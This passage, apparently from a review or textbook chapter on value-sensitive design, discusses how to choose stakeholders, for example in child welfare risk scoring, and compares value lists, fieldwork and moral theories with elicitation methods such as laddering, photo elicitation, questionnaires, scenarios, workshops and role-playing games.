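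Parents and workers said that agencies often punish families who need support. The director of a private agency, who had once been in foster care, said that six open cases mean the agency has failed to help a family six times. Several participants wanted to use data to evaluate agencies and the people who report families. Others proposed smaller caseloads, better training or giving the money directly to families. One administrator suggested calling families "high need" instead of "high risk", but others said they would be uncomfortable with any label from a model.

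Asking families doesn't fully explain the difference, because an earlier study had already asked them. In 2019, Anna Brown and colleagues worked with an agency and asked community members and workers about scenarios related to particular design choices. Their participants also distrusted the system, and the researchers recommended more transparency and better communication. Stapleton and colleagues changed the sponsor, the questions and the participants at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The questions probably mattered, because people have little chance to reject a tool in a meeting about how to design it.

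Independence also had a drawback, since agencies had no obligation to act on the results. The researchers recruited 13 people through an organization for affected parents, which may have attracted critics of the system. They excluded children under 18 and found only one former foster youth and one adoptee. The workshops therefore included almost none of the people the system is supposed to protect, and someone whom an agency left too long in a violent home might see surveillance differently.

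Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a tool to score risk in child welfare cases since August 2016. The county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* states that community engagement and ethical review came first. A paper by Rittenhouse, accepted in May 2026, found that the tool reduced disparities between Black and White children, both in decisions to investigate and in removals from home, although many workshop participants had feared that such tools would make racial bias worse. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found from transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that the caseworkers ignored scores in the middle of the range, paid attention to very high and very low ones, and seldom changed their decisions to match the scores.

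On this evidence, one of the participants' main predictions was wrong for Pittsburgh. But a parent who wants help instead of an investigation still wants help even if the county investigates Black and White families more equally. Research can refute a prediction without changing what a person considers important, so a team should record people's values separately from their predictions.

The county's use of disability data shows how hard it is to interpret a lack of complaints. Fortune (2023) reported that the county said it knew of no concerns about these data from earlier evaluations or community feedback. In April 2026, the advocacy group NCCPR (2026) reported that a federal judge had refused to dismiss a lawsuit by a disabled couple, who allege that the agency took their child because of their disabilities. The algorithm is not a defendant, and the ruling doesn't establish that the couple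 are right. But a lack of complaints may only mean that the people with the most to complain about were not asked or did not feel safe answering.

### Present but not heard

Inviting stakeholders to take part is not enough if the design team doesn't believe what they say. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls this epistemic injustice, in which "someone is wronged in their capacity as a knower". In one form, a listener gives a person's testimony less credit than it deserves. Pozzi and Tacq (2024), in *From design intentions to critical practice*, apply the idea to software that estimates a patient's risk of opioid addiction. The score may depend on facts that have little to do with how much she takes, such as having survived a sexual assault. If her doctor trusts the score over her own account, her testimony is discounted even though she took part in the consultation. The same could happen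 in a design project if the team trusts usage data and dismisses interviews as anecdotes.

In another form, people lack the words for what is happening to them. Fricker's best-known example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because of a professor's repeated advances. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she could not name her reason for leaving, and the office turned her down. The term "sexual harassment" came into use only after women like her had compared their experiences. Wood might have had trouble telling an interviewer which values were at stake in her workplace. The interviewer would have done better to ask what had happened and to let her talk to other women with similar stories.

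People may also be able to state their values but be afraid to. In the child welfare workshops, a parent said that communities hide their struggles instead of asking for help because asking can lead to a report. Sometimes an organization listens but changes nothing, which critics call participation washing. For their study of secondary stakeholders, Ajmani and colleagues interviewed an activist who pointed out that people can participate without having agency.

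Some remedies work after launch. Pozzi and Tacq describe Turkopticon, a tool for workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Before accepting a task, workers can read what others have written about it, which gives them better information and lets them find out that others have had the same trouble.

### The values of the people who start the project

Projects begin with somebody's idea of what needs improving. In *Designing for Justice*, Hamm, van den Brink and van de Ven (2024) argue that teams examine a community's values closely but often don't question this original idea. They imagine a mother, Nadia, using Philips's Baby+ app. In a quiet moment, she reads that her baby should be able to eat solid food by now, and she starts to worry because the baby gagged on some two days ago. If the developers measure success by whether parents feed their children healthily,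 Nadia's worry and her own judgement of her baby do not count. Hamm and colleagues want users to help decide what counts as success, as well as how the app should work.

Their example is invented, and they offer no evidence of how often this happens. The app's advice may also be medically sound, and parents can be wrong about what is good for a baby. But the developers can't tell whether their idea of health is too narrow unless they examine it. The simplest way to do that is to put the client, the funder and the design team on the stakeholder list and ask them what they want, why they want it and what they would regard as failure. A nursing home manager might say that she wants residents to be safe, then explain that she is mostly worried about being sued. The team should know about stakeholders' motives, including this one, but can leave the question of whether they are unjust to the later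 ethical judgement.

### Signs that the selection went wrong

Many mistakes in choosing stakeholders become visible while the team can still correct them.

| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone the team has interviewed operates the system | The team skipped indirect stakeholders | Recruit people who appear in the data or do extra work because of the system |
| Nobody can explain why the team left out a group | The team chose people who were easy to reach | Write down a reason for each omission and ask an outsider to challenge it |
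| One person speaks for a whole group, or staff speak for residents | Members of the group are hard to recruit | Find several members who differ from each other, and mark second-hand views as such |
| No one questions the project itself | The questions took the product for granted, or the client was in the room | Ask what people want to improve before showing them the product, and use an independent interviewer |
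| People agree in the meeting and complain elsewhere | They fear the consequences of speaking | Hold separate sessions, with a co-leader whom they trust, and keep their answers anonymous |
| People feel that something is wrong but can't say what | They lack words for it | Ask for particular incidents and let people compare them |
| Comments change details but never the measure of success | The initiators have not examined their own values | Interview the initiators and let stakeholders propose other measures |
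| A new group complains after launch | The list was incomplete, or the product has spread | Add the group and repeat the research with its members |

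## Starting from a list, from the field or from a moral theory

Once a team has chosen whose values to look for, it can start from a value list and ask which entries apply to its product. It can also start in the field, where people live and work, and wait to name any values until it has seen what matters there. A third option is to start from a moral theory and use the theory's central question to think of values the product might affect. A team can do more than one of these, but the order matters because, for example, a nursing home resident who has just read the word "privacy" on a card will probably talk about privacy.

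### What the common lists contain

Value-sensitive design has had a list of values since its early years. *Value Sensitive Design*, a paper by the method's developers, mentions eight values that computing researchers had already worked on, including privacy, trust and freedom from bias. The full early list has twelve. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz drew up ten values to describe what motivates people in any culture. The nineteen values that van Gaans-Riteco and colleagues used in their nursing home review come from the same theory but are divided more finely. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena (2019) instead collected 84 documents with ethical guidelines for AI and sorted the contents into eleven themes. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (Bednar and Spiekermann, 2022) reproduces these themes along with the words that Jobin and colleagues counted under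 each.

| List | Entries |
|---|---|
| Early value-sensitive design (12) | Human welfare, ownership and property, privacy, freedom from bias, universal usability (everyone can use the system), trust, autonomy, informed consent, accountability, identity, calmness, environmental sustainability |
| Schwartz (10) | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence, universalism (concern for all people and for nature) |
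| Jobin and colleagues (11) | Privacy, transparency, trust, dignity, solidarity, sustainability, responsibility, justice and fairness, freedom and autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence |

The lists differ because their authors had different aims. The developers of value-sensitive design looked for values that computers tend to affect. Schwartz described people's values in general. Jobin and colleagues recorded what companies, governments and other organizations publicly promised about AI. As a result, privacy is missing from Schwartz's ten values, while pleasure appears only in his list, as hedonism. Bednar and Spiekermann add that AI guidelines mostly concern preventing harm and tend to neglect the good a technology could do.

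None of the three lists has an entry for human contact, although relatives of nursing home residents and much of the American public worry about losing it. A team could put it under benevolence or solidarity, but only after someone had brought it up.

Some entries are also very broad. Jobin and colleagues' theme of justice and fairness includes equality, accessibility, diversity and redress, so two people who choose it may want different things from a product.

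### Lists in recent AI studies

Researchers still use lists to study AI, partly because a survey needs fixed options. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) surveyed 109 people about system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot before the user types anything. They sorted these instructions into seven topics, such as communication style and safety. For each of three randomly assigned topics, participants chose up to five of thirteen values from value-sensitive design and explained their choice. They chose privacy, freedom from bias, human welfare and accountability most often, each with a selection rate above 50%.

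In another question in the same survey, participants divided 100 points among ten possible benefits of system prompts. They gave the most to safety (16.3 points on average) and accuracy (16.2). Value-sensitive design's usual list has no separate entry for accuracy, so a team that offered only values from that list could easily have missed how much these participants cared about correct answers. The two questions aren't strictly comparable, though, because a benefit is not quite the same as a value.

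In *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026) started a design exercise from a list of ten values: accountability, autonomy, creativity, efficiency, growth, identity, ownership, privacy, sustainability and trust. Eighteen designers each chose one value and had 20 minutes to sketch an AI product for other designers, with help from tools such as ChatGPT. Most chose efficiency. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues suspect that the designers' everyday software had narrowed their imagination, since most digital products already aim for efficiency. A simpler explanation is that the task was to help designers at work. One participant who chose efficiency was thinking of the tight deadlines and badly allocated resources at their own studio.

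After choosing a value, 16 of the 18 designers struggled to turn it into concrete ideas. One, who had chosen creativity, explained it to ChatGPT several times before realizing they meant something more specific, the ability to make unexpected connections between distant concepts. If an experienced designer needs several attempts to work this out, a researcher can't learn much about what a person has in mind from a tick beside "creativity" in a survey.

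### The case for starting in the field

In their influential paper *Values as Lived Experience* (2009), Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Poole and Susan Wyche argued against starting from a list. They objected that value-sensitive design used a ready-made classification of values, gave little guidance on how to study people, and had researchers choose their concepts before they met stakeholders. They argued that researchers who apply a list to a case project the list's values onto it.

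This can happen even when researchers are careful. A researcher who starts with a list of twelve values writes interview questions about those twelve, sorts the answers under the same headings and reports that people care about them. Unless she keeps a record of answers that don't fit, her results can't show that the list lacks an important value.

Le Dantec and colleagues wanted researchers to begin with people's own experience. They illustrated this with three studies that used photo elicitation, in which researchers use photographs to get people talking. The studies were about homelessness, housework and RFID tags (small radio chips that let a device identify an object without touching it).

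A list would be more useful for some of these subjects than for others. A team studying RFID tags could identify many of the relevant values from the list of twelve, because a chip that strangers can read raises obvious questions about privacy and informed consent, and both are on the list. The list would be less helpful for studying housework. Someone may iron shirts because her mother did, take pride in a clean kitchen or resent being the only person who notices the dirt, but none of the twelve entries would lead an interviewer to ask about family habits, pride or a fair division of chores.

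A list might at least have prevented a serious omission in research on algorithms in homelessness services. *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (Kwon, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Showkat and colleagues, which found that researchers in that field gave most weight to academic values such as novelty and performance. They often overlooked privacy violations and the danger of reproducing the conditions of homelessness. Anyone working through the twelve values would have come across privacy, but the danger of keeping people homeless is more likely to come up in a conversation with someone who has been through the system several times than in reading a list.

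The critics themselves chose the three photograph studies as illustrations. The studies make it plausible that fieldwork uncovers values that fit no list, but they can't show how often this happens, because nobody studied the same people with a list for comparison.

### Universal and local values

In 2012, Alan Borning, one of the developers of value-sensitive design, and Michael Muller argued that the method's supporters should tone down their claim that some values are universal. They also wanted researchers to put lists of values into context, let readers hear more from participants, and make it clearer when the researchers were speaking for themselves.

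A list of values without an author or a date seems to describe what all people value. If the eight values in the early paper came with their history, readers would see that computing researchers had written about them, mostly in the 1990s. The list would be just as useful for reminding designers of values to consider, and people would probably feel freer to add to it.

Alsheikh, Rode and Lindley (2011), in *(Whose) value-sensitive design*, studied how 11 Arab people used technology in long-distance romantic relationships. Some findings resembled earlier research on intimacy in Western countries. The important differences concerned what Arabic culture expects of men and women, and participants used the technology to act out these conventional roles. In an earlier workshop paper on Arab couples, *Understanding online communication through Arab eyes*, Lindley, Rode and Alsheikh (2010) argued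 that designers build Western values into communication technology, while Arabic values influence how people use and adapt it.

Suppose a woman in such a relationship keeps her video calls short because her family would disapprove of long ones. A researcher looking for autonomy may record a violation, while the woman may see it as consideration for her parents. Schwartz's list would be more helpful here because it includes tradition and conformity. The problem is partly the choice of list, and a team can reduce it by choosing another.

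The findings suggest that a researcher should expect local values alongside familiar ones. They don't settle whether any values are universal, because eleven people can't represent Arabic culture and the similarities with Western couples give some support to the view that certain values appear in every culture.

### Prayer as a test case

Prayer is a good subject for comparing a field study with lists, because software designers rarely think about it. In South Korea, a generative AI service called Chowon already offers Christians personalized Bible verses. Kwon and colleagues wanted to know how AI might change the experience of praying and began with eight people who prayed at least five times a week.

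For two weeks, these eight wrote diary entries about their prayers. They noted where they were, what they prayed about, how they felt before, during and after, and what an imaginary magical tool would do to improve the experience. Kwon and colleagues interviewed each person before and after the diary period, then inferred values from the participants' habits. For example, some participants kept a prayer journal or preferred to pray in seclusion, which the researchers took as signs that they valued self-reflection. The researchers also identified serenity, community and authenticity this way, and participants took authenticity to mean sincerity and a genuine connection with God.

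The table compares these findings with the nearest entries on the three lists.

| What participants described | Nearest entries | What a team using the list could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Going over the day and promising God to do better | Autonomy, self-direction | The effort is part of the value. One man disliked a prayer that ChatGPT had written for him because it left him nothing to work through |
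| Relief after telling God their worries | Calmness | Relief came from confiding in God, and also from recognizing an answer in a sermon or a friend's remark |
| Praying with others, which helped some people and inhibited others | Solidarity, privacy | Company can encourage people to pray and also make them say what listeners want to hear |
| A genuine connection with God | None that is close | Technology may damage the connection simply by being there |

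A team with a list would have caught part of this. By looking for privacy, for instance, it would have found a woman who sometimes cries when she prays in church and can't pray more deeply if someone might see her. It would have had a much harder time finding authenticity, which turned out to be central. When Kwon and colleagues showed four imaginary AI prayer aids to 21 Korean Christians, many felt that the mere presence of AI made prayer less authentic, particularly if it took too much control. Kwon and colleagues conclude that designers should regard leaving AI out as a legitimate choice. A team working from a list of autonomy, privacy and calmness might instead have designed a soothing, private prayer app with plenty of settings.

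The researchers started in the field, but they still brought ideas of their own. They knew the earlier literature on prayer, which names values such as confession and thanksgiving, and they asked participants how technology might help. They also chose the labels for the values. In their overview they call one of the four values self-improvement, but in the detailed findings they call it self-reflection, which is not quite the same. They tried to recruit people of any religion, but all eight diarists were Christians. The diarists were aged 20 to 28, and seven were women. Older believers, or Buddhists, might have described other values.

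### What people forget to mention

Fieldwork can also miss values, because people don't always think of everything they care about. Samuel Bond, Kurt Carlson and Ralph Keeney tested this in *Generating Objectives* (2008). In three studies, participants wrote down their objectives for a decision that mattered to them, then marked every objective on a longer list that was relevant to them. On average, they had not thought of nearly half of the objectives they marked. They rated these as almost as important as the ones they had thought of themselves. Bond and colleagues found similar results in a case study at a high-tech firm.

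An objective is often closer to a goal than to a value, but values are probably just as hard to recall, if not harder, because people seldom put them into words. A researcher who asks a daughter what matters to her about her father's care, and stops when she runs out of answers, may therefore have heard only about half of what matters to her.

The figure of one half may be too high, though. Marking an item on a list takes little effort, and people may agree that something matters because they have just read it. The experiments on constructed preferences give good reason to suspect this. The importance ratings are some reassurance, but participants gave them after seeing the list, so the list could have influenced the ratings too. Even if much of the effect comes from suggestion, people probably still forget enough to make checking worthwhile for a team.

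Using a list also takes much less work than fieldwork. For the diary study alone, Kwon and colleagues held 16 interviews of about an hour each and analyzed more than 100 diary entries to learn about eight people. Neumann and colleagues got answers from 109 people with one survey.

Surveys with a fixed list also make groups comparable. Jakesch and colleagues could compare practitioners with the American public because both groups chose from the same twelve values. If the groups had answered in their own words, one might have talked about fairness and the other about not being cheated, and the researchers would first have had to decide whether they meant the same thing.

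A list can also protect values that no participant mentions. The child welfare workshops, for example, included no children. Future generations and the natural environment can't take part in any workshop. If human welfare and environmental sustainability are on the list, anyone who leaves them out at least has to explain why they don't apply.

### Moral theories as prompts

A team can also use questions from moral philosophy to help it think of values. Bednar and Spiekermann tried this with 71 master's students in information systems. Twenty-four worked on a fictitious smart teddy bear and 12 on a fictitious app for bicycle couriers. The other 35 worked in teams on a real telemedicine platform, which connects patients with a doctor by video and then refers them to specialists.

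After about six hours of lectures on the theories, the students answered one question from each. Utilitarians judge actions by their consequences for everyone's well-being, so the first question was about benefits and harms. The other questions came from virtue ethics, which concerns good character, and deontology, which concerns duties that hold whatever the consequences. The students described 1,471 positive and negative implications. Two coders found that 1,264 of these concerned values, and sorted them into 113 values, including 47 virtues such as patience and honesty.

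| | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics | Deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question, in short | What benefits and harms would follow if many people used this? | Which virtues or vices could it encourage? | Which of your principles, fit to be a universal law, would it support or harm? |
| Value ideas | 583 | 386 | 295 |
| Different values | 78 | 79 | 74 |
| New ideas per student or team, without repeats | 9.3 | 5.9 | 2.5 |
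| Share of intrinsic values (good in themselves) | 46.7% | 21.0% | 56.9% |

Students came up with twice as many ideas using utilitarianism as using deontology, but hardly any more distinct values. The values they raised with utilitarianism were mostly familiar ones such as health, privacy and profit. With deontology, they more often thought of freedom and equality. About two-thirds of the ideas prompted by the question about character concerned virtues, and some of these were less obvious. For instance, students wondered whether a child with a constant digital companion would become less brave, and whether long video sessions would make doctors more considerate. Human contact, which is missing from all three lists, came up for all three products.

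For each product, at least half of the students mentioned privacy in answer to the utilitarian question, and more than half mentioned it again under deontology. Bednar and Spiekermann suspect that some of these answers reflect public discussion more than moral reasoning. Even without a list of values to work from, people may name the ones they have already heard about.

The students rarely mentioned the environment. Under utilitarianism, a quarter of those working on the teddy bear and the courier app mentioned environmental protection, but nobody did for the telemedicine platform. *The Power of Ethics* (Bednar and Spiekermann, 2023), a second analysis of the same students' work, reports that 1.1% of the value ideas were environmental and 10.5% were social, while about half concerned individuals. Traditional moral theories are mainly about human beings, which may partly explain why environmental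 values were so rare. Anyone working from Jobin and colleagues' themes would have come across sustainability for every product.

Bednar and Spiekermann compared the students' values with those eleven themes and concluded that the moral questions had led students to values far beyond them. The students covered every theme for every product, except sustainability for telemedicine and transparency for the teddy bear. But the matching was generous, since durability counted towards sustainability and monetary benefits towards beneficence. Comparing the number of values, 113, with the number of themes also means little, because each theme groups many narrower values. The two gaps are a good argument for using a list as well as the moral questions, since parents might want to know what a teddy bear with a microphone is recording.

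### How far to trust the comparison

All the students answered the utilitarian question first and the deontological question last. By then they may have been tired or have already used their best ideas. Bednar and Spiekermann chose this order after two small pilot studies. In one pilot, participants answered the deontological question second, and it still produced the fewest ideas. In the other, which compared separate groups of participants, utilitarianism again produced the most ideas and deontology the fewest. The ranking may therefore be real, but the size of the differences is uncertain.

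More seriously, no group worked from a list. Bednar and Spiekermann compared the moral questions with product roadmapping, in which a company plans features by looking at technical trends, competitors and customers. On average, the roadmaps contained about five value ideas and no harms. The moral questions added about 18 new value ideas and ten harms. However, Bednar and Spiekermann asked for product features in the roadmapping exercise, but asked directly about consequences in the utilitarian question. A plain request to list everyone the product might hurt could have worked just as well, without the six hours participants spent on philosophy.

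No child, courier or patient took part either, so the 113 values are the students' informed guesses about what might matter to these stakeholders. Students can suggest that couriers will miss human contact, but some couriers may have taken the job because they like to be left alone. Counting values also can't settle the separate question of whether a value needs a moral theory to justify it.

### Which to use first

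None of these researchers compared starting from a list with starting in the field on the same project, so the evidence about order is indirect. It favors starting in the field and showing people a list toward the end of the research. A list shown at the beginning can influence every later answer, and the team can't undo this. If the team waits, the list can still remind people of what they forgot, and the team will already have a record of what people said without prompting.

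The team should keep the values people raise themselves separate from those they pick from a list. A resident might bring up her visitors' privacy herself but tick environmental sustainability only when she sees it on a card. Both may matter to her, but she has explained only what she wants for her visitors, so the team still has to ask what she had in mind when she ticked the card.

Moral theories seem most useful before the team talks to anyone. Bednar and Spiekermann's students mentioned about five additional stakeholder groups when they answered the moral questions, compared with about two in their roadmaps, so the exercise can help a team decide whom to interview. The question about character is worth asking even in a short session, since 44 of the 47 virtues came up in response to it and the lists taken from computing and AI guidelines include little about character. The team should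 keep its guesses out of the opening interview questions, or it will have the same problem as with a list.

Sometimes a team should start from a list. If the law protects certain rights, the team needs to check those whatever people say in interviews. A list is also the better start for comparing several groups, or the same group over several years, because everyone has to answer the same question. It may be the only practical start when the people affected can't speak for themselves, or when the team has two days and no access to stakeholders.

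A team that has to start from a list can use two with different origins, such as Schwartz's values and the AI guidelines, and leave space for values on neither. When it reaches stakeholders, it should ask for an example each time someone ticks a word.

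## Getting people to say and show what they value

People find it easier to give examples than to name values. When Pommeranz and colleagues asked six people about their lives and work, the participants talked easily about things that mattered to them, such as having nice colleagues, but some could not connect these with a value. Many methods for eliciting values therefore start with something concrete, such as a habit, a photograph or a story, and work toward the value. Researchers can also infer values from what people do, which doesn't require a conversation but makes other mistakes more likely.

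### Asking why, and asking again

Laddering is an interview technique used in marketing. The interviewer asks why a concrete preference matters, then asks why the answer matters. The woman who wants to work at home gives flexibility as her reason, and autonomy as her reason for wanting flexibility.

The interviewer should write down the woman's own words at each step, because the researcher supplies the name at the top. The interviewer can reasonably stop when the woman begins to repeat herself or says she wants the thing for its own sake.

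Going back down the ladder is also useful. Software engineers do this with KAOS, a method for working out what a system should do. They find broader goals by asking why someone has a goal, and narrower ones by asking how to achieve it. If the interviewer asks the woman how else she could govern herself at work, she may mention choosing her own hours. She may also say that working at home would be pointless if her employer recorded every keystroke. A team that knew only that she liked working at home could easily have built a system that recorded them.

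Laddering takes little preparation, but it takes about an hour per person, which is one reason for the interest in AI interviewers. The team learns why people want something, so it can look for other ways to serve the same value. The main danger is that after the third "why" people may feel cross-examined and make up a reason to satisfy the interviewer. A ladder also follows only one reason at a time. The woman may also want to be at home when her children get back from school, but this won't come up if every question is about independence.

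Pommeranz and colleagues use the ladder only to illustrate what a situated value is, and leave testing laddering to future research. They also interviewed counselors, who help clients put their values into words. The counselors start with a picture the client likes, or an event or animal that represents the client, and slowly move on to why the client chose it. They advised taking small steps, avoiding checklists and not judging the answers. If a client said contradictory things, they would politely ask for more detail instead of pointing out the contradiction. This advice comes from only two interviews, but it is easy to follow.

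### Photographs, diaries and prompts

In photo elicitation, which Le Dantec and colleagues also used, the researcher can bring pictures to the interview or ask participants to take their own. Participants who take their own may bring up things the researcher would never have thought of.

Pommeranz and colleagues asked each participant to spend a week taking at least ten pictures of things they considered important, half at work and half at home. Participants uploaded the pictures to a website and tagged them in their own words, without a definition of "value". They then chose which pictures to discuss, so they could take intimate ones without having to show them to anyone. In the interview, they explained why they had taken each picture, and the researcher interrupted as little as possible. The researcher also asked what was missing from the pictures.

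One participant, a senior manager at a consulting company, photographed a traffic jam from inside his car. As long as he was on time, he found it relaxing to sit there alone with his music after a busy day. An interviewer with a prepared set of questions would be unlikely to ask about this. His enjoyment could matter a great deal to a company designing navigation software, which would probably assume that every driver wants to get out of the jam.

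This method requires a week of attention and an interview from each participant, and the researchers then have to analyze the recordings. It also works better for things people can see. A nursing home resident can photograph her armchair, but not her fear that nobody will come when she rings. One of the six participants found it hard to photograph recurring everyday situations. Tags alone can be puzzling too, as when someone labeled a picture of a laptop on a dinner table "calm".

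Diaries let researchers follow people's lives without being there, but participants have to remember to write, and they may write about things the project can't use. Experience sampling solves part of this problem by sending prompts to people's phones during the day, so they can answer a few short questions on the spot. But the prompts interrupt people, and the same questions soon become boring, so people start to ignore the prompts. Pommeranz and colleagues cite a field study by Hsieh and colleagues in which compliance rose by 23% when participants could see charts of their own answers.

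### Questionnaires about values

The best-known questionnaires come from social psychology. In Milton Rokeach's 1973 survey, people rank 36 values by importance. The Portrait Values Questionnaire measures Schwartz's ten values without naming them. Respondents read descriptions of people, such as a man who likes surprises and wants an exciting life, and say how similar they are to each one. Each value has several descriptions, and the researcher averages the answers.

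A questionnaire like this takes little time, and a team can send it to thousands of people and compare the results. The descriptions are also a little closer to real life than a single word such as "stimulation". But four of the six people in the study by Pommeranz and colleagues found the questionnaire difficult. One said that the first sentence of a description often fitted her but the rest did not. The results are also hard to use in design. A designer can't tell from a high score for self-direction whether someone wants to work at home, choose her own projects or switch off a fall detector.

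### One comparison of three methods

To find out whether these methods give the same picture of a person, Pommeranz and colleagues compared the questionnaire answers, the participants' own photo tags and the values the researchers found in the photo interviews. The participants were three women and three men aged 24 to 53, with different jobs and family situations. They filled in the questionnaire after the week of photography and the day before the interview, so that its wording couldn't influence what they photographed.

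To compare the results, the researchers had to translate everyday words into Schwartz's ten values. For example, they counted "fun" as hedonism and "freedom" as self-direction. Most of the values then matched across all three methods, but every participant's results had some differences.

| Value | In the questionnaire | In the photo tags and interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Important to four people | Almost absent. One man hinted at it when he spoke of being tolerant toward his children |
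| Achievement | Not among the important values of the senior manager | He talked about results, recognition and being proud |
| Power | Fourth most important to a man with his own business | Absent |
| Efficiency, health and challenge | Not visible in the results of a woman who worked part-time at a university | She brought up all three |

Some of these differences are easy to explain. Universalism means concern for all people and for nature, and someone can care deeply about both without finding anything to photograph in an ordinary week. Participants answered the questionnaire about themselves in general but took the pictures on particular days. Pommeranz and colleagues suggest that the man with his own business may consider some things important even though they play a smaller part in his daily life.

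The translation could also have produced some of the matches and mismatches. The researchers counted "work-life balance" as self-direction, but a father who uses the phrase may mean he wants to be there for his children, which is closer to benevolence. Another team might have classified the same words differently and found a different level of agreement.

The comparison of six people shows that two reasonable methods can give different accounts of the same person, but the sample is too small to show how often this happens or whether it depends on age, sex or occupation. The comparison also can't establish which account is right, because the researchers had no independent measure of what the participants valued. They asked about life and work in general, so the study doesn't show which method would work best for a fall detector or a medical algorithm.

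None of the methods revealed much about trade-offs. One man volunteered that he had given up a 20-minute commute for a job he would enjoy more, but few others mentioned anything similar. A design team usually needs to know how much privacy someone would give up for safety, so it will have to ask about such choices directly or put people in situations where they must choose.

### Stories about a technology that doesn't exist yet

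A value scenario is a short story about a future technology in use, written to bring out its effects on people. A good one includes people who never operate the product and continues past the first successful week. For the virtual room in the nursing home, it could follow the daughter on holiday somewhere without a phone signal. The researcher reads it with relatives and asks what the daughter would feel, what she ought to do and what the home should have told her.

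Writing a story takes a day or two, and it gives people something to react to before the developers have built anything. However, the writer decides what happens. Pommeranz and colleagues criticize value scenarios for giving little guidance on how to elicit values and for favoring values the designers already know about. If the story is about a daughter's guilt, for example, relatives will talk about guilt. The researcher can reduce this problem by leaving the ending open or asking people to write the next scene.

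Engineers can also generate the situations systematically. Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, propose five steps for automated vehicles:

1. The developers make cautious first assumptions about what stakeholders value.
2. They build a simple model of how the vehicle and the people around it interact, including each one's goals, beliefs and possible actions.
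3. They use the model to search for situations in which the goals conflict.
4. They show these situations to stakeholders, for instance as an animation.
5. They correct the assumptions and the model, and repeat the search until the results fit what stakeholders say.

Their example is a cyclist who feels intimidated when cars pass too closely. The developers first assume that the car gives little weight to the cyclist's comfort. The model then produces situations in which the car obeys the law but still makes the cyclist uncomfortable. When the developers vary the lighting and the road surface, cyclists may explain that they also mind the noise or getting splashed, which a rule about distance would not cover.

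This kind of search can find conflicts that no storyteller would think of, but only among the things in the model. If the developers leave puddles out of the model, a cyclist has to bring them up. Rakow and colleagues offer the cyclist as an illustration and report no trial with real cyclists. They also suggest letting people report a vehicle's objectionable behavior once it is on the road, so that developers can check its records. This would help with unforeseen problems if the vehicle had recorded the relevant details.

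### Workshops

A workshop is harder to organize than interviews, because the participants all have to be free at the same time and someone has to lead the discussion. But participants can react to each other, and a patient may realize what she wants only when another patient asks for the opposite. Another drawback is that confident people can set the direction for everyone else.

In the 2026 dissertation *I'm a Designer, So Why Research?*, Sörries developed a workshop for professional designers with little research experience. He suspects that designers can't fully reflect on values with their usual tools, such as personas (profiles of imaginary users). He also thinks research methods often make little use of designers' strengths.

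Sörries's workshop has four phases. Participants use activity cards to make a value map and also work with value scenarios. Afterwards, the designers assign cards with the names of values to the scenarios, consider what these values mean for the design and document the results. Sörries tried the workshop in two projects, one with patients on donating health data and one with citizens on donating data about how they travel. Together they produced six value maps and twelve scenarios. He then turned the method into a printed toolkit called "be part", with a guide, cards and separate materials for the workshop and the analysis.

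Data donation is a good subject for a workshop because few people have a settled opinion about it. The trials were meant to test whether the method is feasible in real projects and how to improve it, but a feasible workshop may still miss values that a few long interviews would have found. Sörries completed the toolkit after the trials, so the trials are better evidence for the earlier version of the method than for the box of cards.

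### Playing through a dilemma

In a role-playing game, people have to act on their values instead of describing them. In *Beyond Value Elicitation*, De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025) designed one about digital privacy and tried it with ten people aged 21 to 66, in two groups. The players played themselves. A researcher acted as game master, telling the story and playing the other characters.

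The game had eight scenarios and a finale. In one scenario, a concierge asks the players to help him set up an online account and a secure password. They can help him properly, rush through it or refuse, without knowing that he has a useful clue. The players kept diaries during the game and could ask a chatbot for advice. One group played for a little over two hours and the other for almost an hour and a half. Both groups then discussed how the story compared with their own lives.

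The researchers sorted the diaries, chatbot questions, discussions and their own notes into tables, with help from AI. They gave the tables to a version of ChatGPT they had instructed to work like an anthropologist, and it wrote a profile of each player. According to one profile, the player knew that sharing an email address was risky, gave in when the others insisted and later regretted it. The profile presents this as a tension that helps to explain the player's decisions, instead of averaging it into a medium privacy score.

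To test the profiles, De Ninno and colleagues had the players answer ten new yes-or-no questions a few days later. One was whether they would scan a QR code on a flyer outside a café to get a 50% discount. Using the profiles, the model predicted 81% of the answers correctly. With the tables and a description of the game but no anthropological instructions, it predicted 68%. With the tables alone, it predicted 51%, about chance level.

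The result is promising, but it is weaker evidence about values than it may seem. With ten people answering ten questions each, the difference between 81% and 68% is only about 13 answers. Many of the questions probably have an answer that most careful people would give, and De Ninno and colleagues don't report how well a simple rule such as "always refuse" would have done. They also didn't compare the game with an ordinary interview. Even a correct prediction that someone won't scan a QR code doesn't show whether the reason is, for example, that she values privacy or that she doesn't know how to scan one.

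The model predicted only six of the ten answers that one player, who had a background in law enforcement, gave to the later questions. During the game, this player seemed very knowledgeable and often influenced the group's decisions, but left the decision to the others when the situation was uncertain, so the game never tested how much the player really knew. In the later questions, the player was willing to scan a QR code outside a bar without checking where it came from. A confident manner can mislead an experienced interviewer in the same way.

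Games have their own problems. One player shared an email address mainly to find out what would happen next in the story, which shows curiosity about the game more than indifference to privacy. Another withdrew early because the plot resembled a scam they had experienced. A team that uses a game to study a painful subject should tell players the subject beforehand and make it easy to leave.

The best reason to run such a game is that players can surprise themselves. Some who had called themselves cautious took risks during the game and noticed the discrepancy only afterwards. A researcher can ask about the discrepancy while everyone still remembers what happened, and the player's explanation may be more useful than either the self-description or the action.

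### Following a public discussion

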